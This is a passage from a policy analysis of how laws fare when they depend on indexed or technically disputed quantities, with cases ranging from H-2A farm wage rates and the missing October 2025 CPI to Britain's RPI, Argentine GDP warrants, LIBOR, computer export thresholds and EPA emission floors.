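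The FDIC's rule also gives fewer people a reason to sue. A higher audit threshold relieves banks of a burden, and most of the more than 100 comments supported the proposal. The overtime rule would have cost private employers about $2.7 billion in its first year, by the department's estimate. A plaintiff must normally show an injury, which is easy for an employer whose payroll would rise but hard for someone who thinks more banks should be audited.

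The FDIC's rule has not yet produced an automatic adjustment, so its survival so far means little. Indexing has a longer record under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in the areas where they operate. Since 2005, the FDIC and other regulators have used a similar formula to adjust the definitions of small banks under that act, without notice and comment for each adjustment. This shows that agency indexing can last two decades, but not that a court has approved it.

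The federal appeals court in Washington upheld an indexed formula for oil pipeline rates in *Association of Oil Pipe Lines v. FERC* (1996). Congress had told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 1992 to create a simpler method for setting these rates, but it did not name an index. The commission chose price ceilings that change every year with producer prices, and it reviews the formula every five years.

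In 2024, the same court struck down a change to the commission's formula, from producer price inflation plus 0.78 percentage points to inflation minus 0.21 points, because the commission had made it without a new round of notice and comment. The court left the earlier formula in place. The commission can therefore apply its formula each year without inviting new comments, but it must invite comment before changing the formula. The Department of Labor wanted Judge Jordan to accept roughly this distinction.

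An agency still needs some legal authority over the number it wants to index. In 1992 the Treasury considered adjusting capital gains for inflation by regulation, so that investors would pay tax only on their real profits. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Treasury could not do this because Congress had defined a gain by what the asset cost, and the Treasury had no authority to redefine cost as an inflation-adjusted amount.

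### A quarterly rate and a private company

Indexing also raises the question of who may do the calculation. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a rate that changes four times a year with the help of a private company. Telephone companies must pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and others. The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit, estimates how much the programs will need and how much revenue the companies will earn. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews the estimates and sets the rate, which is roughly:

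rate = expected program costs ÷ expected company revenue

If the programs need $2 billion in a quarter and the companies expect $6 billion in revenue, the rate is about 33 percent. The actual rate was about 36 percent in mid-2025.

Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, which had passed it on to a private company. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the combination was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had given enough guidance without setting a maximum rate, because it had specified who pays, what the money is for and that the amount must be sufficient for those purposes. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that letting an agency raise money without a numerical limit hands over a power that belongs to Congress.

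The challengers also complained that the FCC almost always accepted the company's figures, which take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The majority relied on the FCC's legal control. The company must follow the FCC's rules, and the FCC can change the company's estimates before they become binding.

This rate depends on forecasts of spending, while an indexed threshold depends on growth since a base period. But the decision makes it hard to argue that a number is unconstitutional merely because it changes without a vote or because a private body helps calculate it. It can still matter which official is in charge. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down automatic budget cuts because an official removable by Congress controlled them.

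### The pattern and its limits

Courts have most readily accepted formulas that Congress wrote, and they have enforced one against an agency that tried to avoid it. An agency's own formula seems safest when Congress gave the agency power over the number, the index fits the law's purpose, and the agency took comments on the formula. The overtime rule's formula went through one round of comments, but Judge Jordan did not think that was enough, and he found that the rule failed the other two conditions.

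This is a cautious reading of a few cases. *Texas v. Department of Labor* is the most detailed ruling against agency indexing, but it is one trial judge's interpretation of an unusually worded statute, and other judges do not have to follow it. The judge had also already found the underlying salary threshold unlawful, so the updates would have been struck down even if indexing were allowed.

The 1996 pipeline decision carries more authority because it came from an appeals court, but judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, so indexing is now harder to defend when an agency relies on a general grant of power to justify it.

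Congress could have avoided most of the overtime dispute with one sentence allowing the Labor Department to index the salary threshold and publish each new amount without seeking public comment. Employers could still have argued that the original threshold was too high, but not that the department lacked the power to update it.

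## What happens when the statistic is revised, distrusted or discontinued?

An indexing formula works only while someone keeps publishing the index, and the law that relies on the index often doesn't require anyone to publish it. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) ended a wage survey that the Labor Department needed to set minimum pay for nearly 400,000 seasonal farm jobs. As of early December 2026, the Labor Department still has no replacement method that a court has accepted.

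### The end of the Farm Labor Survey

American farms may hire foreign seasonal workers on H-2A visas only if the Labor Department certifies that this will not "adversely affect" the wages of US workers in similar jobs. The department therefore sets an hourly minimum wage for each state or region, called the adverse effect wage rate. For decades, with few exceptions, this minimum equaled the average farmworker wage in USDA's Farm Labor Survey. *USDA Wants to End Farm Labor Survey* (Clayton) describes the survey as a twice-yearly survey of about 18,000 farms, part of a series of farm wage data that goes back to 1910.

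Growers complained that the survey pushed pay up faster than the cost of living. The complaint had some basis in the formula, because a minimum set at the average wage can raise the next average. If half of a region's workers earn $16 an hour and half earn $20, the average is $18. If every farm then has to pay at least $18, the average rises to $19 even if nothing else changes. The real effect is weaker because the minimum applies only to farms that use the visa program.

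USDA first tried to end the survey in 2020. The United Farm Workers union sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the move because the Labor Department could not meet its legal obligations without the data. The Labor Department also tried to freeze the wage rates for two years, but the same court blocked the freeze in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Blocks Trump's New Guest Worker Wage Rate Rule* (2020).

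USDA's second attempt to end the Farm Labor Survey succeeded. A 2023 Labor Department rule had kept the survey for most jobs but used general wage data for jobs such as truck driving, which raised some workers' minimum wage above $25 an hour. Louisiana sugarcane growers sued, arguing that the department should rely on the survey. On August 25, 2025, Judge Robert Summerhays (2025), in *Judgment*, struck down the whole rule on a motion that the government did not oppose. Three days later, the department's Office of Foreign Labor Certification, or OFLC (2025), announced that it would return to its 2010 method, which depended entirely on the survey. The same day, USDA posted its notice ending the survey, arguing that no statute required it and that the Labor Department's own wage data were better.

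Those data come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which does not cover farms. It reaches farmworkers mainly through labor contractors, companies that supply crews to farms and usually pay less than farms do. For this reason, the Labor Department had rejected the survey in 2010 as a general basis for farm wages. The department now plans to add farms to the sample, but the results will not be available until 2027.

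The U.S. Department of Labor's *Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for the Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* (2025) changed the formula as well as the survey, although the department could have kept the average. The new method took effect on October 2, the day the rule appeared. The department reasoned that Congress had never defined an adverse effect on wages and had left the method to the department's discretion, and that very high rates could make the program unusable.

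California's minimum fell from $19.97 an hour to the state minimum wage of $16.90, according to the California Farm Bureau's *District Court Rules Against Labor Department's Late 2025 Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026). *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the Labor Department expected the rule to shift about $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers. That is roughly $6,200 for each of the 398,258 positions certified in fiscal 2025.

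### The ruling of August 2026

The union and a group of farmworkers sued in November 2025. They challenged the rule the Labor Department issued after USDA decided to end the survey, but not USDA's decision itself. In May 2026, Judge Kirk Sherriff refused to block the rule while the case continued because the workers had not shown irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Court Declines to Halt DOL Wage Cut for Seasonal Farmworkers*, 2026). He ruled for them on the merits on August 26. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order on Parties’ Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) finds the four parts of the rule it reviews arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for agency action without a reasonable explanation.

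The department's pay scale had two tiers. The lower tier, which the department expected to cover 92 percent of jobs, was set at the 17th percentile of wages, and the upper tier, for the most skilled 8 percent, at the 50th. The department took these percentiles from the H-1B visa program for skilled workers, but that program has four tiers and uses the 17th percentile only for the lowest. The judge accepted that two tiers could be reasonable, since farm wages vary with skill, but not that a wage below what five-sixths of workers earn could be the market wage for nearly every job.

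The rule also reduced the minimum to offset the free housing that farms must provide. The department took the typical monthly rent for a four-bedroom home, converted it to a weekly amount and divided it among eight workers:

hourly deduction = monthly rent ÷ 4.345 ÷ 8 ÷ 40

For a rent of $2,000, this gives about $57.50 a week, or $1.44 an hour. But the deduction applied to every hour worked, so someone who worked 60 hours in a week would lose about $86 for the same housing. The judge also found that the deduction contradicted the regulation requiring free housing, which the department had left in place. Farms must also house some US workers but could make the deduction only for foreign ones, which gave farms a reason to prefer foreign workers.

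The third part was the new survey itself. The department had not addressed the fact that contractors' crews earn less than other farmworkers, or considered ways to correct for this. The workers proposed two. The department could keep the last rates based on the farm survey and raise them by the growth in contractors' wages, or it could use contractors' wages and add the usual gap between them and farm wages. The department objected that the first method relied on old data. The judge held that the department had to consider feasible alternatives, but did not choose between the two methods.

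The last part concerned mixed jobs. Under the rule, a worker's main task determined pay for all tasks. In the court's example, someone packs fruit three days a week, a job with a median wage of $17.10, and drives a heavy truck the other two, a job with a median of $27.62. The rule would base that worker's whole wage on packing, while the 2023 rule would have based it on driving. The department had not considered paying for each task separately, which would average about $21.30 if the minimums matched those medians.

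The ruling on procedure was more favorable to the department. The judge agreed that losing the survey was good cause to skip notice and comment when choosing a new data source, because the department had to publish new rates by December 31, 2025, and its method required data that no longer existed. But this did not justify skipping notice and comment for the tiers, the housing deduction or the rule for mixed jobs, because none of them followed from losing the survey. The department also cited a labor shortage caused by immigration enforcement. The judge found little evidence of a widespread shortage and noted that the visa program has no cap, so farms could have hired more workers at the old rates.

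A court that finds a rule unlawful normally strikes it down, which restores the previous rule. Here the previous rule depended on the discontinued survey, so striking down the new one would probably have left farms with no adverse effect wage rate. Both sides agreed that the judge should avoid this if he ruled for the workers. He therefore declared the rule unlawful but left it and its lower wages in force, and ordered the department to produce a new method promptly.

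The judge postponed the question of back pay until there are new rates to compare with the current ones. On September 2, the U.S. Department of Labor told employers in *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) that they owe nothing yet and that it disputes the court's power to order back pay. Any back pay would run only from the date of that notice, so the claim does not cover what workers had already lost by then, which was roughly $2 billion if the department's own estimate was right.

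Wallace reports that the department has until December 30 to issue a new formula, and that wages will automatically return to the earlier rates if it misses the deadline. The program had no such fallback in 2025.

### A dismissal and a missing month of prices

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said the numbers were rigged, without offering evidence. The bureau routinely revises its job figures because many employers answer late, and the commissioner does not compile the figures. William Beach, who ran the bureau during part of Trump's first term, called the dismissal groundless. The White House later nominated E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a critic of the bureau, and withdrew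 the nomination within two months.

The dismissal did not change any tax bracket or merger fee. The tax statute names the bureau's index, so the IRS must use whatever the bureau publishes, and public distrust has no legal effect. This protects taxpayers from an official who dislikes an honestly produced figure, but the IRS would also have to use a falsified one. Weaver's warning that automatic triggers politicize statistics applies only loosely here, because the president was angry about job counts, which do not adjust the brackets.

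The federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, stopped the bureau's staff from collecting prices for the price index. Continuum Economics' *Preview* (2025) notes that they returned to finish the September index because Social Security needed it for its annual benefit increase. October's index had no similar deadline. Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) reports that the bureau canceled it, since the missing prices could not be collected weeks later.

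BLS recovered some October prices from non-survey sources, but its tables show a dash for the overall index. In a statement reprinted by US Inflation Calculator, the bureau said it "cannot provide specific guidance to data users for navigating the missing October observations". The Cleveland Fed, which produces running estimates of current inflation, used its own model to fill the gap, as its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains.

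The tax brackets for 2027 depend on average prices from September 2025 through August 2026, a period that includes the missing October index. Congress specified which version of the chained CPI to use, but not what to do when a month has no value. The IRS could have averaged the eleven available months or estimated the twelfth. Readers cannot tell which it did from the amounts it published for 2027.

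Leaving out October raises the average slightly, because October comes early in the window, when prices were still relatively low. If prices rose steadily by about 3 percent a year, the average would be about 0.1 percent higher. That would raise the threshold for the top rate by around $700 and save a single person in the top bracket about $50 in total.

The gap also affected months for which the bureau published an index. The bureau surveys each rented home only every six months, and takes the sixth root of the six-month change in rent to get a monthly change. It had no rents for October, so it first carried earlier values forward, in effect assuming that rents had not risen that month. Because housing makes up about a third of the index, this probably lowered the overall level by a little under 0.1 percent until the bureau surveyed the same homes again in April. The bureau later tested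 four other ways to fill the gap.

The shutdown also interrupted the spending survey behind the chained CPI. After consulting outside economists, BLS decided to adjust the weights on the responses it had, mainly to publish on time. Later revisions of the chained index will therefore depend partly on that adjustment.

Investors in inflation-protected Treasury bonds had better instructions. The bonds' terms provide that if the CPI for a month has not appeared by the end of the next month, the Treasury calculates a substitute from the latest 12-month change:

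October 2025 = September 2025 × (September 2025 ÷ September 2024)^(1/12)

With the published values of 324.800 and 315.301, this gives 325.604, which the Treasury used. That figure was probably about 0.3 percent too high, since the November index was only 324.122, but the terms bar the Treasury from replacing the substitute with a better figure later. Because investors and the government had agreed to the calculation in advance, they had nothing to dispute.

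The shutdown delayed the first GNP estimate for July–September 2025 until December 23, but this did not affect the merger thresholds because the FTC had until January 31 to publish them.

### Britain's Retail Prices Index

The publisher of the UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) considers it a poor measure of inflation but still has to publish it every month. Government bonds, many private pensions, rail fares and student loans have all been linked to it.

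The flaw is that, for many goods, the RPI combines the price changes of similar items by taking an ordinary average of their price ratios. Suppose one shirt rises from £10 to £20 while another falls from £20 to £10. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the method shows a 25 percent increase even though the two shirts together cost the same as before. If both prices return to their old levels the next year, the method shows another 25 percent increase. Over the two years, the index rises by 56 percent (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56), although both shirts are back at their original prices. A geometric mean, which the UK's main consumer price index uses for most goods, gives √(2 × 0.5) = 1, or no change, in both years.

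Actual prices rarely move that sharply, but in 2010 the Office for National Statistics changed how it collected clothing prices, and the new data varied more. The gap caused by the formula grew from about 0.5 percentage points a year to about 0.9.

Section 21 of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 made the Retail Prices Index (RPI) hard to correct. The UK Statistics Authority must publish the RPI and may change it. Before doing so, it must ask the Bank of England whether the change is fundamental and would materially harm the holders of certain old index-linked government bonds. If the Bank says yes, the authority also needs the consent of the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister. The government had promised early repayment of those bonds if such a change occurred, so consent could be expensive for the Treasury. The last of the bonds matures in 2030.

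In January 2013 the National Statistician concluded that the RPI's formula did not meet international standards but recommended keeping it because users valued continuity. The index lost its status as an approved National Statistic that March, but this affected no contracts. The government kept selling bonds linked to the RPI, though it had already moved most welfare benefits to the lower consumer price index. A House of Lords committee criticized this as "index shopping" in 2019 and estimated that the 2010 clothing change alone gave bondholders about £1 billion a year.

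In 2019 the authority asked for permission to change the RPI. Successive Chancellors refused consent for any change before 2030, when the authority will no longer need it. From February 2030 it plans to calculate the RPI with the data and methods of CPIH, a consumer price index that includes homeowners' housing costs. The RPI will continue from its existing level, but its annual growth will probably be nearly a percentage point lower.

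Because the bonds run for decades, estimates of bondholders' losses from that difference have reached around £100 billion, with a matching gain for taxpayers. The trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer pension schemes, which held many of the bonds, asked the High Court to stop the change. They argued that the authority was replacing the RPI with another index under the same name, which the 2007 act did not allow, and that the Chancellor had wrongly ruled out compensation. Mr Justice Holgate rejected the claim in September 2022. He held that the power to change the index covered its data and methods, and that the act protected only the holders of the old bonds.

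I think most readers of section 21 would say the court was right that a duty to keep publishing an index does not require keeping its mistakes. But investors had paid prices that reflected those mistakes, so by then any correction would take money from someone.

Whether a private pension scheme could switch from the RPI to another index depended on a few words in its rules. The rules of the Barnardo's charity scheme tied pensions to the RPI "or any replacement" adopted by the trustees. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that the trustees could not move to a lower index while the RPI still existed, because nothing had replaced it. Schemes whose rules let trustees choose any suitable index could switch.

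### Argentina's change of base year

In its 2005 and 2010 debt restructurings, Argentina issued securities that paid investors extra when the economy did well. The contract set a real GDP hurdle for each year. A payment fell due only if GDP was above that year's hurdle and had grown faster than the hurdle, which for 2013 meant growth of more than about 3.22 percent. A lifetime cap limited total payments.

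The national statistics institute, INDEC, calculated the index and already had poor credibility. The government had interfered with its price data since 2007, and official inflation ran at around 10 percent while private estimates exceeded 20 percent. Understating inflation saved the government money on inflation-linked bonds. It also tended to overstate real growth, which made payments on the GDP-linked securities more likely.

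In 2014 INDEC began measuring GDP in 2004 prices instead of 1993 prices. A newer base year is normally an improvement. Under the new measure, 2013 growth was about 3.0 percent, just below the hurdle for payment, whereas an official monthly indicator in 1993 prices had suggested about 4.9 percent. Argentina announced that no payment was due.

The drafters had foreseen a change of base year and included a conversion:

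adjusted hurdle = original hurdle × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices)

The dispute was about which years to use in the ratio. If each year's hurdle uses that year's GDP, the new prices cancel out, and the test is whether GDP in 1993 prices grew by more than 3.22 percent. If one ratio converts both years, which was in effect Argentina's approach, GDP in the new prices must have grown by more than 3.22 percent, and it did not. The contract's wording favored a separate ratio for each year. But that required a full-year 2013 GDP figure in 1993 prices, which INDEC never published because it had changed the base year.

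Palladian Partners and other funds sued in London. In April 2023 the High Court ruled for them based on the contract's wording and accepted an estimate of the missing figure. Argentina had to pay the claimants about €643 million plus interest, and about €1.33 billion in total to holders of the euro securities. It lost its appeal in 2024. Holders of the dollar securities lost a separate case in New York that year on procedural grounds.

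The investors did not have to prove that Argentina changed the base year in order to avoid paying. A borrower that controls the statistic will attract that suspicion anyway, so either the calculation needs to be especially clear or someone else needs to do it.

### LIBOR and the banks that reported it

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It determined interest on mortgages, business loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. It was calculated from banks' estimates rather than from actual loans. Each morning a panel of banks estimated the rates at which they could borrow, and the administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

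Trimming the extremes limits how far one bank can move the average, but not by enough to make manipulation unprofitable. With 16 banks, eight answers remain. A bank that lowers its answer by 0.04 percentage points, while staying among those eight, lowers the average by 0.005 points. On a position of $20 billion over three months, this is worth $250,000. Traders who held such positions asked colleagues, and sometimes other banks, to raise or lower their answers. During the financial crisis, banks also had a reason to report low rates across the board, because a high one suggested that lenders distrusted them.

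Barclays paid about $450 million to US and British regulators in 2012, and fines across the industry totaled more than $9 billion. Prosecutors had less success in the criminal cases, and even after years of trials it was hard to say when an answer to a hypothetical question was false. A US appeals court threw out two traders' convictions in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court quashed two more in 2025 because the trial judges had misdirected the juries.

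Regulators improved the supervision of LIBOR, but by then banks made few of the loans it was meant to measure. In 2017 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that it would stop pressing banks to submit rates once 2021 ended. The main dollar LIBOR rates ended on June 30, 2023.

Many older contracts had no usable fallback. Some required the parties to telephone banks for quotes, which banks were unlikely to give. Others fell back on the last published rate, which would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed one for its remaining life. Bonds often required every holder's consent to change the interest rate.

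Congress dealt with these contracts in the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of March 2022. Where a contract lacked a workable replacement, the act supplied one chosen by the Federal Reserve. It was based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which comes from actual overnight loans backed by Treasury securities. Since secured loans are safer and cheaper, the act added a fixed amount to keep the new rate close to the old one. For three-month LIBOR:

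replacement rate = three-month SOFR rate + 0.26161 percentage points

The addition was the median gap between the two rates over five years. It could not match the daily gap, so some borrowers gained slightly and others lost. The act also protected parties from lawsuits for using the replacement and did not change contracts that already had a clear replacement.

### Comparing the fallbacks

| Index | Fallback before the problem | Who settled the number | Result |
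|---|---|---|---|
| Farm Labor Survey | None | Labor Department, under court review | Unlawful rule left in force |
| Chained CPI for taxes | None for a missing month | IRS | Small sums at stake |
| CPI for Treasury bonds | Formula using the latest 12-month change | Treasury, by formula | Payments continued |
| RPI | Consent needed for harmful changes | Chancellor | Known flaw kept until 2030 |
| Argentine GDP | Conversion that needed an unpublished figure | English courts | About €1.33 billion owed |
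| LIBOR | Often unworkable or missing | Congress and the Federal Reserve | Automatic replacement |

The rule for Treasury bonds is the best of these for a temporary gap. It takes effect on a set date, uses only figures already published and makes the substitute final. Copying it into the tax statute would take a few lines. The rule would work badly for an index that had ended permanently, because the estimate would keep projecting one year's inflation into the future. For that case, the bonds' terms let the Treasury choose another index after consulting the BLS.

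For farm wages, Congress or the department could have adopted the workers' first proposal years earlier, as a standing rule:

new minimum = last minimum × (contractors' wages now ÷ contractors' wages then)

If contractors' wages had grown by 4 percent, California's minimum would have risen from $19.97 to about $20.77. Congress used this method to join the ordinary and chained CPIs for taxes. The method uses the replacement survey only to measure wage growth, so it matters much less that contractors pay below the average. It would also have removed the department's only accepted reason for skipping public comment. It would not have prevented the whole dispute, because the department wanted lower wages and could still have proposed them through the normal process.

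A similar link would have settled the Argentine case. The contract could have fixed a single conversion at the last full year that INDEC published in both sets of prices. On the 2013 figures, the investors would then have received nothing. Or it could have required an independent economist to estimate GDP in the old prices, which would have favored the investors. By 2014 both parties knew which clause would help them, but neither knew when they signed, so either clause would have been fair then.

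No fallback could have made correcting the RPI painless. But if a clause had let the statisticians fix errors without consent, while preserving the level of the index, bond buyers would at least have had warning not to pay for the error. The consent requirement instead legally protected the flaw for as long as the old bonds lasted.

The hardest case to draft for is an index that is still published on time but that people have good reason to distrust. In March 2021, LIBOR's regulator used its powers to announce that the main dollar rates would stop being representative after June 2023, and many newer contracts treated such a finding as a reason to switch to another rate. The UK's statisticians made a comparable judgment about the RPI in 2013, but no bond or statute gave it any effect. Section 1(f) gives nobody the power to make such a finding about the chained CPI. Giving the Treasury that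 power would be risky, because the Treasury collects more tax when the index is too low.

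## How have laws fared that relied on a disputed technical quantity?

Consumer prices and GNP are hard to measure, but statistical agencies already measure them for general use. Congress has also written laws that depend on numbers officials must produce specifically for those laws, using judgment that other experts can reasonably dispute. It has done this for computer speed, emissions from the cleanest factories, the output of a new fuel, the federal deficit and growth in spending on doctors. The laws on the deficit and doctors' pay adjusted automatically, while the other three needed a new rule for each adjustment.

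### Counting a computer's operations

The United States has long required a license to export powerful computers to some countries, because such computers can help design weapons and break codes. Until 2006 the Commerce Department stated the cutoff in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated MTOPS from a computer's specifications, using a formula called composite theoretical performance, rather than timing the computer on a real task.

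The table shows the threshold for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The first two thresholds applied before the government sorted countries into groups. The figures through 2002 come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

| Date | License required above |
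|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

None of these increases was automatic. The president announced each change of the 1990s and early 2000s, and Commerce then amended its regulations, as it did in October 2000 with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Under a defense law passed in 1997, the president also had to justify increases to Congress and wait six months before raising the level at which exporters had to give advance notice of a sale. One such increase took effect on August 14, 2000, and the administration announced the next round 16 days later. Congress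 cut the wait to 60 days that October.

The threshold roughly doubled every year from 1992 to 2002, so a fixed schedule would have worked well for that decade. A law that doubled 195 MTOPS each year would have reached 199,680 in 2002, close to the actual 190,000. But the same schedule, starting from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006, would have become useless, reaching about 98,000 by 2023, when the actual threshold was 70.

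Updating by hand also left errors in the regulations. One provision used a cutoff of 500 MTOPS to decide which license applications got a special review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this number while raising the main threshold. The "as adjusted" wording in the FTC's merger rules avoids this problem.

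### What the auditors objected to

Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticized nearly every increase. The administration argued that computers below each new threshold were too widely available to control. As McLoughlin and Fergusson point out, no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", so officials used forecasts of what manufacturers would soon sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, and set the threshold slightly above it, at 28,000.

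The law also required the president to address every military use of computers up to the new level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 22 such uses in the president's report, while a government-funded study listed 172.

The forecast behind the 2002 threshold increase was wrong. Officials expected ten companies to be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, early that year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that, as of May, only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher threshold. Commerce officials told GAO they lacked the resources to do a formal study.

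The auditors' own criticisms were hard to reconcile. In 2000 they called the controls ineffective because anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, far above the threshold. Two years later they objected that the government had raised the threshold beyond what some countries could build themselves. The State Department replied that clusters had made the controls ineffective in any case, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful computer. Better forecasts would not have settled this dispute, because the agencies disagreed about what the number was supposed to measure.

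Computers could still be dangerous after they became common. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers had at least six times that rating.

### Replacing the metric

A Stanford study commissioned by the government concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but the government kept using it for another eleven years.

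The formula depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. It also counted simple operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this overstated those processors' usefulness for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

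The delay had several causes. Every alternative was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that no measure would work and that the government should drop the controls. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, which was a fair point while nobody could agree on a better one. Congress had also written the old formula into the 1997 defense law, and Commerce maintained in 2002 that replacing it would take a new statute. The president eventually simply reported a new formula to Congress, and Commerce adopted it by rule.

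The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers:

adjusted performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

A computer without vector processors reached the 0.75 threshold at 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3), while a vector computer reached it at about 0.83 teraflops. The formula was easier to calculate and better targeted, but the Bureau of Industry and Security described the 0.3 weight as "a rough approximation" of how the two types compared on typical tasks. Officials had moved some of the judgment from the calculation into the choice of weights.

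The choice of 0.75 was no easier to check. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not determine from the agencies' records why they had chosen it over other levels. Officials had relied partly on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on results that owners submit. Commerce replied that the organizers test entries at random and that an exaggerated result would damage a manufacturer's reputation. The Top500 is the closest thing in this case to a published statistic, and it was probably reliable enough to show which computers existed, though it couldn't show which were dangerous.

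The threshold for computer exports applied to fewer and fewer sales. In fiscal 2000 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved 247 licenses, worth $259.6 million, and denied five. In fiscal 2005 it approved 13, worth $4.4 million, and denied none to the countries of greatest concern among those allowed to buy. A small number of licenses is not a failure if they cover the computers that matter, but there is little evidence that these did. Enforcement was also weak. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory despite the rules, and by early 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700 checks on how buyers were using exported computers.

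Commerce still raises this threshold by rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) moved it from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because ordinary business servers were approaching the old level. The countries that coordinate these controls expected the increase to leave room for a few years' growth.

Newer controls on AI chips have a different weakness, which is that companies can design chips to stay under the limits, whereas taxpayers can't change the consumer price index used to adjust tax brackets. In October 2022 Commerce restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia legally designed chips for China that stayed under the second limit. A year later, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains, Commerce dropped that limit and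 added one on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area. For example, a data-center chip with a performance score of 3,000 would have a density of 5 at 600 square millimeters, below the cutoff of 5.92 for a full license requirement, but a density of 6 at 500 square millimeters, above the cutoff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added this limit to prevent future workarounds, but a designer can still get under it by making the chip larger.

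### The best-performing 12 percent of factories

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on toxic air pollution using what factories already achieved. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the "best performing 12 percent" of those for which EPA has data. EPA can set a stricter limit after considering the cost, but it can't set a weaker one, however much compliance costs.

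If EPA has test results for 100 brick kilns, it averages the 12 lowest. A kiln may have a low result because it has a good filter, because its clay happens to contain little fluorine, or because it was tested on an unusually good day. The 12 kilns that emit the least mercury may also not be the 12 that emit the least acid gas, so limits set separately for each pollutant may together be stricter than any real kiln has achieved.

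Companies and environmental groups have fought over these choices for more than 25 years, mostly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. EPA at first identified the equipment that the best performers used, then set the floor at the highest emissions of any plant that used the same equipment properly. The court rejected this method in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001) because Congress had tied the floor to what the best plants achieved, not to what the worst plant with similar equipment did. EPA made much the same mistake in its 2003 limits for brick kilns, and the court struck those down in 2007.

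By then the brick companies had already had to comply. When EPA wrote new limits in 2015, the best-performing kilns included some that had installed filters to meet the old ones. The companies complained that an unlawful rule had made the next rule stricter. The performance of the best kilns, like the average farm wage, is an index that depends partly on the law that uses it. Congress had partly foreseen this problem and told EPA to exclude plants that had only recently met certain very strict limits.

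EPA now handles variation between tests with a statistical formula. It estimates a level that a future test of the best performers should stay under 99 percent of the time:

limit = average + t × √(s² × (1/n + 1/m))

Here s² is the variance of the test results, n is the number of results, m is the number of test runs averaged to check compliance, and t is a standard statistical multiplier that depends on n. If 12 results average 10 units with a standard deviation of 4, and inspectors will average three runs, then t is about 2.72 and the limit is 10 + 2.72 × √(16 × (1/12 + 1/3)), or about 17. The limit representing the "average" achieved by the best plants is therefore about 70 percent above their actual average.

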